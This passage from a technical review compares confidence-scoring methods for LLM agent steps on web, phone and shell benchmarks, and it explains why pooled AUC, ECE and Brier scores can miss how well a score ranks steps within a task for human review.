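With labels from the judge, the experience bank still has the best AUC in all twelve settings, and it leads on all three metrics in ten of them. The two exceptions are on live websites. Stated confidence has a slightly lower ECE with GPT-5.4 (0.188, against 0.199 for the experience bank), and reasoning first has a slightly lower Brier score with Qwen3-Next (0.283 against 0.286). The experience bank's lead over the other six methods is therefore fairly robust to the choice of labels.

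The absolute scores vary much more. Here is the AUC of every method with GPT-5.4 under the judge's labels.

| Method | Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | AMEX | InterCode-Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.317 | 0.521 | 0.691 | 0.498 |
| Entropy | 0.299 | 0.516 | 0.628 | 0.511 |
| PRO | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.377 | 0.516 |
| Stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.758 | 0.629 |
| P(True) | 0.699 | 0.608 | 0.776 | 0.639 |
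| Reasoning, then a number | 0.690 | 0.627 | 0.764 | 0.638 |
| Experience bank | 0.835 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.694 |

Perplexity and entropy rank Mind2Web steps worse than chance, including under the matching rule, because the agent's wording tends to be more predictable on the steps it gets wrong. With Qwen3-Next, entropy has an AUC of 0.249 on Mind2Web, so reversing the ranking would give 0.751. But entropy from the same model has an AUC of 0.790 on AMEX, where reversing the ranking would give 0.210. Knowing whether to reverse it requires labels from the benchmark being used.

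Calibration varies even more. Under the judge's labels, the experience bank's ECE ranges from 0.057 to 0.244 across the twelve settings, while PRO's reaches 0.873 on AMEX with GPT-5.4, where its Brier score is also 0.873. The judge accepts 87.5% of the steps in that setting, so a method that reported zero confidence for every step would get about the same scores.

Measured calibration depends partly on whether a rule or a judge marks the steps. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, switching from the rule to the judge lowers ECE from 0.710 to 0.590 for entropy, from 0.459 to 0.335 for reasoning first, from 0.396 to 0.314 for P(True), and from 0.176 to 0.076 for the experience bank. These drops of 0.08 to 0.12 leave the order of the methods unchanged. All four methods tend to be overconfident, and the judge marks 12 percentage points more steps as correct, which narrows the gap between confidence and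 accuracy without any change in the confidences.

When the judge replaces the rule, the experience bank's AUC with GPT-5.4 rises from 0.704 to 0.835 on Mind2Web but falls from 0.764 to 0.667 on live websites. Each change is larger than the gap between the best and second-best method in most settings. The rise on Mind2Web makes sense if the critic gives high scores to valid alternatives that the rule rejects. The judge and the critic may also favor the same clicks because both are language models. GPT-5.4 favoring its own verdicts can't be the main cause, because the critic running on Qwen3-Next reaches 0.828 with the same judge. On live websites, the key-node rule raises the AUC of a critic that lowers its scores late in a run, and the judge's labels may remove that advantage.

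### What the bank adds to the critic

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter, using GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web under the matching rule.

| Version | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.704 |
| One hindsight label per step instead of five | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.676 |
| Random records | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.682 |
| Productive records only | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.671 |
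| No bank | 0.318 | 0.332 | 0.672 |

Without the bank, ECE is nearly twice as high, but AUC is only 0.032 lower. The bank mainly corrects how confident the critic is and does much less to improve how it ranks steps. Random records alone achieve about 70% of the reduction in ECE, even though they may be unrelated to the action being scored. They show the critic cases in which it was overconfident, which may be enough to lower its scores. Productive records alone leave AUC the same as without a bank.

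On Mind2Web, the hindsight labels work almost as well as the benchmark's own. Filling the bank with the reference labels instead lowers ECE only from 0.176 to 0.169, while on AMEX the same change lowers it from 0.183 to 0.154. The wording of the hindsight prompt may have helped on the web tasks, because one of its criteria is whether the agent selected "the element a careful annotator would pick", which is close to the Mind2Web rule. The bank then gives the critic some information about how the benchmark labels steps, which none of the rival methods get.

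### Comparison with a constant forecast

The Brier skill values below compare the experience bank with a constant forecast of the base rate. They are calculated from the Brier scores and base rates that Zeng and colleagues published.

| Setting | Labels | Base rate | Constant's Brier | Bank's Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 | rule | 0.194 | 0.156 | 0.206 | −0.32 |
| Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 | judge | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.159 | 0.27 |
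| Mind2Web, GPT-4.1 | judge | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.224 | −0.12 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-Next | judge | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.143 | 0.22 |
| Mind2Web-Live, GPT-5.4 | rule | 0.303 | 0.211 | 0.225 | −0.07 |
| AMEX, GPT-5.4 | judge | 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.01 |
| AMEX, GPT-4.1 | judge | 0.840 | 0.134 | 0.136 | −0.01 |
| AMEX, Qwen3-Next | judge | 0.751 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.21 |

On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, whether the critic beats the constant prediction depends on the labels. On AMEX with the same model, the critic's AUC of 0.800 and ECE of 0.057 look good, but its Brier score is almost the same as the constant prediction's. Because 87.5% of the steps are right, the constant prediction leaves little room for improvement.

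The other methods (perplexity, entropy, P(True) and reasoning first) do worse than the experience bank on the same actions. Only one of their 24 results in the table's six judge-labelled settings beats the constant. Reasoning first scores 0.182 on AMEX with Qwen3-Next, where the constant scores 0.187. On live websites under the judge's labels, the experience bank scores 0.259 with GPT-4.1 and 0.286 with Qwen3-Next, both worse than stating 0.5 at every step.

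Brier's worry that nobody knows the base rate in advance is partly justified when an agent moves to a new kind of task. Someone who used GPT-5.4's AMEX base rate of 0.687 as a constant forecast on Mind2Web would score 0.40 under the rules, about twice the critic's 0.206. The worry matters much less within a single deployment, where estimating the base rate from 100 labelled steps, each from a different task, would on average add less than 0.002 to the constant's score of 0.156.

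The experience bank is meant for systems without human labels, but the share of its stored steps that the hindsight labeller marked as productive gives a rough running estimate of the base rate. None of the six baselines always predicts this share. Such a baseline would also need no human labels, and comparing the critic with it would show how much the critic gains from looking at the proposed action.

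Someone who collects 100 labels can use them to recalibrate the critic instead of replacing it with a constant. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a model that judges steps in mathematical solutions, and the ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.011. That model already ranked steps well, with an AUC of 0.972. Most critics of agent steps rank poorly, and recalibration can't fix that, but it could remove much of the overconfidence that makes their skill values negative.

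### Human markers

Human labels could show whether the rule or the judge is closer to the truth. Nobody has published them for the runs of Zeng and colleagues, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected them in *AgentProcessBench* for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of other agents. These runs come from five models working on question answering, web research, function calls and customer service. Two experts labelled every step as right, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps are reasonable but achieve little, such as opening a valid link that returns an error.

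The two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, so people can label agent steps fairly consistently if they have clear instructions. Three language models had also labelled the runs for reference, and their labels matched the final human ones on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. The experts could see the models' labels while they worked, so Fan and colleagues checked for undue influence by having a separate group relabel 100 runs without seeing those labels. The new labels agreed with the old ones on 84.1% of steps.

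Fan and colleagues then tested how well 20 language models could label steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, matched 81.6% of the human labels, while three versions of GPT-5.2 matched 70% to 75%. The best open model and the best closed model both labelled too many steps as right and had particular trouble with neutral steps. Some of the steps that the GPT-5.4 judge upgraded on Mind2Web and AMEX may therefore be ordinary errors that it wrongly accepted. However, the percentages don't carry over directly, because Zeng and colleagues used two labels, which removes disagreement between right and neutral.

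Even careful human labels depend on a convention. Fan and colleagues instruct annotators to mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake that the agent hasn't yet corrected. In the failed booking, selecting the double room at step 5 would be marked wrong because the room belongs to the wrong package, but it would be marked right if annotators judged only the click.

Base rates under human labels can also be very different from those on Mind2Web. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduced 278 computer tasks with about 5,000 human-labelled steps, of which only about 500 are wrong. A constant forecast of 0.9 would have a Brier score of 0.09 on these steps, so a score of 0.15 would be worse than that constant forecast, though it would be respectable on Mind2Web. The agents and tasks also differ between the two benchmarks, so labelling may not explain the whole difference in base rates.

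### Single clicks by frontier models

A click on a named target is much easier to mark as right or wrong than a step in a long task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot and an instruction, and counted a click as right if it landed inside the target's box. They tested eight ways of getting a confidence score from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four datasets.

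The results depend more on the model than on the method. The best method on each dataset had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4, 0.62 to 0.73 for Claude, and 0.79 to 0.97 for Gemini. The highest value, 0.966, came from asking Gemini for its confidence on the ScreenSpot-V2 dataset. Asking GPT-5.4 and Claude the same question gave 0.556 and 0.524, hardly better than guessing.

Gemini's high AUC needs some caution, because AUC can be high when mistakes are easy to recognise as well as when a model has good judgment. Gemini hit the target in only 44.7% of cases, on a dataset where small open models managed 88% or more, and its confidences were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Many of its misses may have been gross failures that were easy to recognise.

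Kumar and colleagues also ranked the eight methods for each combination of model and dataset and compared the rankings. Among the three closed models, the average rank correlation was 0.13, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. The researchers advise developers to compare methods again on their own system rather than rely on results from another. The experience bank's twelve wins are also limited evidence of how it would perform elsewhere, since its results cover only three models.

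### Steps in maths problems and conversations

Labeling was easier in two studies outside web and phone tasks because their problems have reference answers. Mavi and colleagues compared two ways of detecting faulty responses. In holistic scoring, a model gives one confidence score to the whole response. In stepwise scoring, it rates each step and the lowest rating becomes the score for the response, so a single doubtful step is enough to flag it.

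In one study, a small Llama model was fine-tuned to solve school maths problems with a calculator and to answer questions in conversations about a text. The conversations averaged 13.5 questions. The model answered 81.2% of the questions correctly, but it answered every question correctly in only 16.1% of the conversations. GPT-5 labelled the steps using the reference solutions, and a manual check of 100 samples from each dataset found more than 96% of the labels correct.

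The best scorer was a Llama model trained to output a confidence. On the conversations, its AUC rose from 0.689 with holistic scoring to 0.952 with stepwise scoring. At a threshold that caught 90% of the errors, the share of false alarms fell from 73% to 17%. On the maths problems, its AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.907. But GPT-4.1-mini, used as an evaluator without extra training, did much better on the maths problems when it saw the whole solution, with an AUC of 0.880 against 0.670 for stepwise scoring.

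Even the trained scorer's gain depends on the label. In the maths results above, the label was whether the reasoning was correct. When the label is only whether the final answer was correct, stepwise scoring has almost no advantage, at 0.872 against 0.869 for holistic scoring. Holistic scoring is also better calibrated on final answers, with an ECE of 0.075 against 0.144. Stepwise scoring marks a solution down for a faulty step even when the final answer is right. Of the 879 test cases, 60 had a right answer despite a faulty step, and stepwise scoring identified 60% of these, compared with 37% for holistic scoring. These detections are useful to someone who wants to catch faulty reasoning, but they are false alarms for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers.

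In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence in each step from agreement between solutions. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem and kept those with the correct final answer as references. A step gets high confidence if it resembles steps that the correct solutions share. A simple version compares the text of the steps. A second version represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and trains a small network to predict which parts correct solutions share. Once trained, the network needs no reference answers for new problems.

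When GPT-4o labelled the steps, the graph version had the best AUC in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with values between 0.581 and 0.808, but it was often poorly calibrated. With Phi-4 on multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages, its AUC was 0.662 and its ECE was 0.356, compared with 0.601 and 0.052 for token entropy. As on Mind2Web, a score based on token probabilities often ranked incorrect steps above correct ones. The average log-probability of a step's tokens had an AUC below 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations, and as low as 0.246. Liu and colleagues say such failures can happen because a model can write a common misconception fluently and because a correct but unusual step can look improbable.

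On PRM800K, a collection of GPT-4 maths solutions with human step labels, the best text comparison reached an AUC of 0.818 and the graph version only 0.656. The labels weren't the only change, because these solutions are plain text and lack the graph structure that the graph version relies on.

Later errors can inflate a step-level score because the steps after a mistake tend to look odd. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on multi-hop questions, excluding every error after the first in each solution. The graph version's AUC changed little, going from 0.808 to 0.789 for a DeepSeek model, from 0.662 to 0.684 for Phi-4 and from 0.647 to 0.616 for Llama.

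Liu and colleagues manually checked 50 wrong solutions from each of two models to see whether the step with the lowest confidence was the one a human had identified as the error. It was in 40 of the DeepSeek model's solutions and 30 of Phi-4's, so the model with the higher pooled AUC also did better within single solutions. However, all 100 solutions were known to be wrong, while someone reviewing an agent in the middle of a task doesn't yet know whether there is an error to find.

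## How can two confidence scores tie on all three metrics and rescue different numbers of tasks?

A reviewer who has time to check one step per task picks the step with the lowest confidence, so only how confidence ranks the steps within each task matters. Pooled AUC hardly measures this ranking, because nearly all of its pairs combine a right step from one task with a wrong step from another. ECE and the Brier score ignore which task a step came from. Two scores can therefore tie on all three metrics even though one gives a task's wrong step the lowest confidence in that task and the other gives it the highest.

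### Same-task and cross-task pairs

Suppose there is one run per task, and task s has r_s right steps and q_s wrong ones. With R right steps and Q wrong ones in total, pooled AUC is an average over R × Q pairs. Both steps come from task s in r_s × q_s of them. Averaging the same-task pairs and the cross-task pairs separately gives

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task:

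w = Σ_s (r_s × q_s) / (R × Q)

If S tasks all have r right steps and q wrong ones, the numerator is S × r × q and the denominator is (S × r) × (S × q), so w = 1/S. For a benchmark of about a thousand tasks, such as Mind2Web, w is about 0.1%. If the order within every task went from completely inverted to perfect and the cross-task pairs stayed the same, pooled AUC would rise by about 0.001, which is one unit in the last decimal place that Zeng and colleagues report.

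The weight w changes when tasks differ in run length or accuracy. Long runs contribute more pairs, so w doubles to 2/S if the standard deviation of run length equals the mean. Differences in accuracy between tasks reduce w, because a task with nearly all steps right or nearly all wrong has few pairs of one right and one wrong step.

In *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, Sudjianto and Liu (2025) prove the split for any number of groups, with credit scoring and fraud detection in mind. They believe theirs is the first formal decomposition, but *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) already has a two-group version, which uses a cross-group AUC from Kallus and Zhou (2019). In Sudjianto and Liu's small example, two groups of three items give nine pairs. The overall AUC is 0.889, although the ranking in one of the groups is no better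 than chance. Because there are only two groups, four of the nine pairs (44%) are within a group, a far larger share than in any agent benchmark.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured w, the share of same-group pairs, on four collections of agent runs. Its items are whole runs instead of steps, and a group consists of all attempts by one model at one task. The share was between 0.003% and 0.07%. The paper also gives an example with two programming tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and one that it solved in one of ten. A score that depends only on the task has a pooled AUC of 0.9 here, but its within-task AUC is 0.5 because all attempts at the same task tie.

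### An example with 200 tasks

In a hypothetical set of 200 four-step tasks, 100 are easy, with three right steps and one wrong, and 100 are hard, with one right step and three wrong. Scores A and B both give confidences near 0.75 on easy tasks and near 0.25 on hard ones.

Each task also has its own small offset, which spaces the easy tasks 0.0001 apart, from about 0.745 to 0.755, and the hard tasks the same way around 0.25. Within a task, wrong steps get a confidence 0.00001 lower than right steps under score A and 0.00001 higher under score B.

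With ten equal bins, all easy steps fall in the 0.7–0.8 bin and all hard steps in the 0.2–0.3 bin. Mean confidence matches accuracy almost exactly in both bins, so ECE is about 0 for both confidence scores. The Brier score is close to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 on both easy and hard tasks, and it differs by less than 0.00001 between the two confidence scores.

For AUC, there are 400 right steps and 400 wrong ones, which make 160,000 pairs.

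| Right step from | Wrong step from | Pairs | In order under A | In order under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy task | A hard task | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| An easy task | Another easy task | 29,700 | 14,850 | 14,850 |
| A hard task | Another hard task | 29,700 | 14,850 | 14,850 |
| A hard task | An easy task | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Any task | The same task | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Total | | 160,000 | 120,300 | 119,700 |

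Exactly half of the pairs in the second and third rows are in order because of the offsets. Of any two easy tasks, one has the higher offset, so all four of its steps rank above all four of the other task's steps. Its three right steps are correctly above the other task's wrong step, but its wrong step is incorrectly above the other task's three right steps. Three of these six pairs are therefore in order, regardless of the order within each task.

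AUC is 120,300 / 160,000 = 0.752 for score A and 119,700 / 160,000 = 0.748 for score B. The difference of 0.004 is the share of pairs in which both steps come from the same task, 600 / 160,000.

Suppose a reviewer corrects the least confident step of each task, and a task succeeds only if all four steps are then right. Under score A, the reviewer finds the single wrong step of every easy task and rescues 100 tasks. Under score B, the reviewer always checks a step that was already right and rescues none. A reviewer who chose steps at random would find the wrong step in a quarter of the easy tasks on average, rescuing 25. The gap between A and B remains with more reviews per task, until the reviewer can check all four steps.

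| Steps reviewed per task | Tasks rescued under A | Tasks rescued under B | Random choice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Pooled AUC can even be higher for the less useful score. A score of exactly 0.75 on every easy step and 0.25 on every hard step has an AUC of 0.75, but it gives all steps of a task the same score, so the reviewer can only choose among them at random. Suppose another score keeps score A's order of steps within each task but sets each task's overall level at random. Its cross-task and pooled AUCs are both about 0.5, but a reviewer using it would still rescue 100 tasks.

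*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling data of uneven difficulty can reverse the order of two methods in this way, and relates the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) looked for such reversals in real data, using 35 uncertainty scores for a language model's answers on four question sets. For some pairs of scores, the one that was better on every question set could fall behind on pooled AUC when the sets were mixed in different proportions. In one case, moving about 13% of the weight between the sets put it one percentage point behind. When the search was repeated on separate data, the required shift was about 17%. The same arithmetic applies when the groups are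 single tasks instead of whole question sets.

### When a review rescues a task

The rule in the example comes from a simulation by Zeng and colleagues, in which a perfect reviewer corrects the m least confident steps of each task. A task succeeds only if no wrong step remains. The reviewer therefore rescues a failing task exactly when all its wrong steps are among the m least confident.

This condition can be written as a single inequality. Let k be the number of wrong steps in the task. Take the wrong step with the highest confidence, and let b be the number of right steps with lower confidence than that one. The reviewer has to get through these b right steps and all k wrong ones, so the rescue succeeds if

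k + b ≤ m

(If steps tie at the edge of the budget, the result depends on which of them the reviewer happens to pick.)

In the failed hotel booking, the only wrong step was the click on the top package, which had a confidence of 0.80. Two correct steps scored lower, the dates at 0.60 and the checkout at 0.70. With k = 1 and b = 2, the reviewer needs three checks to save the booking. Checking three of the six steps at random would find the mistake half the time.

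Random checks become much less likely to catch every wrong step as the number of wrong steps grows. In a run of n steps, the chance that m random checks cover all k wrong steps is C(m, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three checks on an eight-step run, this is 3/8 = 38% for one wrong step, 3/28 = 11% for two and 1/56 = 2% for three. No ranking can save a task with four wrong steps if only three steps can be checked.

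The rule assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that correcting one step doesn't change the others. But if the reviewer had redirected the booking agent to the cheapest package, every later page would have been different, and the agent might have made new mistakes or avoided old ones. The rule also assumes that any wrong step makes the task fail, although agents sometimes recover. It describes what a ranking could achieve on recorded runs, not how many tasks a reviewer would save in practice.

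*ReCast* (2026), which searches failed agent runs for the step that caused the failure, reports a measure close to this rule. Its Hit@k is the share of failed runs in which the root cause is among the k steps the method ranks most suspicious. If each failed run has only one wrong step, Hit@k is also the share that k checks per run would rescue. The paper also reports an AUC that compares root causes with other steps across all runs, and this AUC has the same weakness as any pooled AUC.

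### Equal within-task AUC, unequal rescues

Within-task AUC leaves out the cross-task pairs that pooled AUC includes, but it still doesn't determine how many tasks a reviewer can rescue. On the same 200 tasks, suppose score C orders the steps of easy tasks as A does and the steps of hard tasks as B does, while score D follows B on easy tasks and A on hard ones. Each ranks 300 of the 600 same-task pairs correctly, so both have a within-task AUC of 0.5 and a pooled AUC of exactly 0.75. Their ECE and Brier scores are again almost identical.

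With one check per task, score C directs the reviewer to the incorrect step in all 100 easy tasks, which rescues them. Score D rescues none, because although it ranks the steps of the hard tasks perfectly, each of those tasks has three incorrect steps and the reviewer can correct only one. With three checks per task, C still rescues the 100 easy tasks and D rescues the 100 hard ones. Which score is better therefore depends on the number of checks per task, which AUC does not take into account.

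The same problem can arise within a single task. Suppose a run has four right steps and two wrong ones, which makes eight right-wrong pairs. If the wrong steps have the second and third lowest confidence, one right step ranks below both of them, so two pairs are out of order. If the wrong steps have the lowest and fourth lowest confidence, two right steps rank below one of them, so two pairs are again out of order. Within-task AUC is 0.75 in both cases, but a reviewer who starts from the lowest confidence needs three checks to find both wrong steps in the first case and four in the second. AUC misses this difference because it averages over all pairs, while the rescue depends on reaching the wrong step with the highest confidence.

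A score with a higher within-task AUC can even rescue fewer tasks. Suppose every task has ten steps, one of them wrong. A score that always ranks the wrong step second from the bottom has a within-task AUC of 8/9, or 0.89, but rescues no tasks with one check per task. A score that ranks the wrong step lowest in half of the tasks and highest in the other half has an AUC of only 0.5, but rescues half of the tasks. With two checks per task, the first score rescues every task and the second still rescues half.

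Only a perfect within-task AUC determines the number of rescued tasks at every budget. Every wrong step then scores below every right step in the same task, so the reviewer rescues every task with at most m wrong steps, which is the maximum possible. When within-task AUC is below 1, it is still a much better guide to the number of rescued tasks than pooled AUC, but it can't replace counting them.

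Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, describe a similar gap between ranking and outcome when a model answers a question several times and the answer with the highest total weight wins. Four of five responses give the same wrong answer, each with a weight of 1, and the fifth gives the right answer with a weight of 2. The weights rank the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins by four to two. As in the hard tasks, there are too many errors for a good ranking to overcome.

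### Grouped AUC in advertising and question answering

Advertising platforms had a version of this problem years before language-model agents. In *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2017) found that a model predicting ad clicks could have a better AUC in tests but perform worse in production. Their explanation was that AUC lumps together users and ad positions that behave differently. For example, a user who never clicks adds only negative examples and can pull the AUC down.

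They proposed a grouped AUC (GAUC), which computes AUC separately for each combination of user and ad position, leaves out groups that contain only clicks or only non-clicks, and averages the rest, weighted by how many ads were shown or clicked. This suits the platform's decision, because the platform chooses among ads for one user at a time and never has to decide whether one user is more likely to click than another.

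*Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017) used a version of grouped AUC averaged over users and described it as more relevant to online performance than ordinary AUC. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting purchases after ad clicks, calls grouped AUC the primary criterion in its creators' production system.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. In their version of voting, a model answers a question several times and each answer counts in proportion to its confidence score. The scores can improve the vote only if they differ between answers to the same question. The researchers imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and states those rates as its confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose among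 answers to a question, because they all get the same score.

They tested four kinds of confidence on nine models and four datasets. They measured usefulness by how many fewer answers the weighted vote needed, at a budget of ten, to match an ordinary majority vote. They also measured within-question discrimination, the share of same-question pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Unlike AUC, this measure gives no credit for ties. They computed ECE and Brier scores after temperature scaling.

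| Confidence | Answers saved | Within-question discrimination | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the response | 31% | 59.0% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

The method with the lowest ECE saved the fewest answers, and the method with the lowest Brier score ranked only third. Within-question discrimination ranks all four methods in the order of answers saved. With only four methods, a random order would match perfectly one time in 24, and two of the methods are nearly tied. But the failure of ECE and the Brier score to predict this order doesn't depend on that perfect match, and it is expected when a decision compares only answers to the same question.

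Papers weight "within-task AUC" differently. Taubenfeld and colleagues and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each group by its number of mixed pairs, which gives exactly the within-task term of the split. Zhou and colleagues and Hathidara weight every mixed question or task equally. A run with 15 right and 15 wrong steps has 225 mixed pairs, and a run with nine right steps and one wrong step has nine. Weighting by pairs therefore makes the first run count 25 times as much, although a reviewer with three checks can rescue only the second.

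Studies can also calculate AUC within different groups of steps. In Hathidara's study, all steps of a run share one label, so within-task AUC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. It can be high even if the confidence doesn't indicate which step of a failed attempt went wrong.

### When the pooled metrics do reveal the difference

Scores A and B nearly tie in AUC because the task offsets are larger than the differences within a task. Without the offsets, all easy tasks would share one level and all hard tasks another. A right step under score A would then rank above the wrong steps of every task of the same difficulty, not just those of its own task. The table shows how pooled AUC changes as the gap between right and wrong steps grows relative to the range of the offsets. With one check per task, A rescues 100 tasks and B rescues none at every gap size.

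| Gap between right and wrong steps | Pooled AUC of A | Pooled AUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the spacing between tasks | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A tenth of the range of offsets | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Half of the range | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| No offsets | 0.94 | 0.56 |

Pooled AUC and within-task ranking tend to agree when confidence depends mainly on the step and little on the task. For example, a critic that gives 0.9 to good clicks and 0.3 to bad ones on every website would do well on both.

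The tie in the Brier score also needs small differences within tasks. As Sudjianto and Liu point out, the overall Brier score is simply the average of the groups' Brier scores, weighted by size, so it contains no cross-task comparisons at all. What hides the order of the steps is that the Brier score depends on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a task has a share a of right steps, its mean confidence is also a, and right steps are g higher than wrong ones. Then

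Brier score of the task = a(1 − a) × (1 − g)²

In both kinds of task in the example, a(1 − a) is 0.1875. A gap of 0.00001 barely changes the Brier score. With a gap of 0.1, the Brier score would be 0.152 for score A and 0.227 for score B, where g is negative. A reviewer who uses only the order of the steps gets the same benefit from either gap. On real data, a lower Brier score could also mean that the confidence better matches each task's accuracy, which wouldn't help the reviewer choose among that task's steps.

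The pooled AUC a score can reach from task difficulty alone depends on how much accuracy varies between tasks. If every task has the same share of right steps, a confidence that is constant within each task has a pooled AUC of 0.5. In the 200-task example, where accuracy is 75% or 25%, the best such score reaches 0.75. Using each task's accuracy as the confidence for all its steps gives this maximum for any labelled benchmark. A critic with a pooled AUC well above this maximum probably ranks steps within tasks too, although unusual arrangements of scores can produce a high pooled AUC without that ability.

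Some evidence suggests that task-level differences are large in practice. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on token probabilities with five models on mathematics and science questions. In all 20 combinations, the scores separated questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong better than they separated right and wrong answers to the same question. This result may not fully apply to agent steps, because the steps of a run can differ more than answers to one question do. One step might open a menu and another enter a date, and such differences give a critic more information to use.

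## Do better step scores rescue more tasks when steps are reviewed?

Better step scores rescue more tasks on recorded runs, but the gains are small. Zeng and colleagues used their confidence scores to defer the least confident steps, to send some steps of each task to a perfect reviewer, and to choose actions for the agent to regenerate. All three tests used GPT-5.4, and the experience bank (a critic given records of similar past steps) came first in nearly every comparison. But on Mind2Web, where pooled AUC ranges from 0.32 to 0.70 across methods, success after three reviews per task ranges only from 20.7% to 23.7%.

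A high AUC is even less of a guarantee that more tasks will succeed when the agent carries on after an intervention. In two cases that differed mainly in what happened after the warning, a critic with an AUC of 0.94 lowered an agent's success by more than 25 points, while a signal with an AUC of about 0.6 was part of a system that raised success well above what random escalation achieved.

### Deferring the least confident steps

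In the first test, Zeng and colleagues rank the steps from all tasks together by confidence, defer the least confident fraction, and measure the percentage of the remaining steps that are right. When no steps are deferred, 19.8% are right on Mind2Web and 30.3% on live websites.

| Method | Mind2Web, 25% deferred | Mind2Web, 50% deferred | Live websites, 25% deferred | Live websites, 50% deferred |
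|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience bank | 23.3% | 28.8% | 37.5% | 46.8% |
| Reasoning first | 22.2% | 23.4% | 33.4% | 37.1% |
| P(True) | – | – | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| Stated confidence | 20.1% | 21.9% | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| PRO | – | – | 27.0% | 23.3% |
| Perplexity | 15.4% | 12.4% | 26.5% | 19.5% |
| Entropy | 14.5% | 11.4% | 26.7% | 18.9% |

Perplexity and entropy do worse than random selection, because they defer right steps at a higher rate than wrong ones. The experience bank does best, but on Mind2Web the half of the steps it defers contains only 56% of the wrong ones. A random half would contain 50%, and a perfect choice would contain 62%, because more than half of all the steps are wrong.

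As with pooled AUC, a score can do well on this test by separating hard tasks from easy ones. In the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, deferring half of the steps would remove all the hard tasks and raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, whether or not the score could find the wrong step within a task.

### Correcting the least confident steps of each task

The second test is the simulation that produced the earlier rescue rule. In it, a perfect reviewer corrects the m least confident steps of each task. For comparison, an oracle sends only wrong steps to the reviewer. The last two columns of the table show each method's share of the oracle's gain, calculated from the published success rates. Without review, 2.1% of the 1,009 Mind2Web tasks succeed.

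| Method | ECE | Brier | AUC | Success, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | Share of gain, m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience bank | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.704 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 23.7% | 44% | 66% |
| P(True) | 0.396 | 0.394 | 0.623 | 5.4% | 11.5% | 22.0% | 43% | 61% |
| Reasoning first | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.596 | 4.9% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 36% | 63% |
| PRO | 0.205 | 0.229 | 0.589 | 4.4% | 9.8% | 21.1% | 30% | 58% |
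| Stated confidence | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.502 | 4.9% | 11.5% | 22.8% | 36% | 63% |
| Perplexity | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.340 | 4.4% | 9.5% | 20.7% | 30% | 57% |
| Entropy | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.322 | 4.2% | 9.9% | 20.9% | 27% | 57% |
| Oracle | | | | 9.8% | 21.2% | 34.9% | 100% | 100% |

Even the oracle leaves 65% of tasks failing after three reviews, because they have more than three wrong steps.

Perplexity achieves 57% of the oracle's gain even though it ranks steps worse than chance in the pooled list, probably because some runs are short. A run of three steps or fewer is fully reviewed at m = 3, whatever the confidence scores. If every run had eight steps, the average in a 200-task sample of Mind2Web, three random reviews per task would raise success only to about 6%. Perplexity raises it to 20.7%, so the tasks with few wrong steps are probably mostly short ones, where almost any review order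 works.

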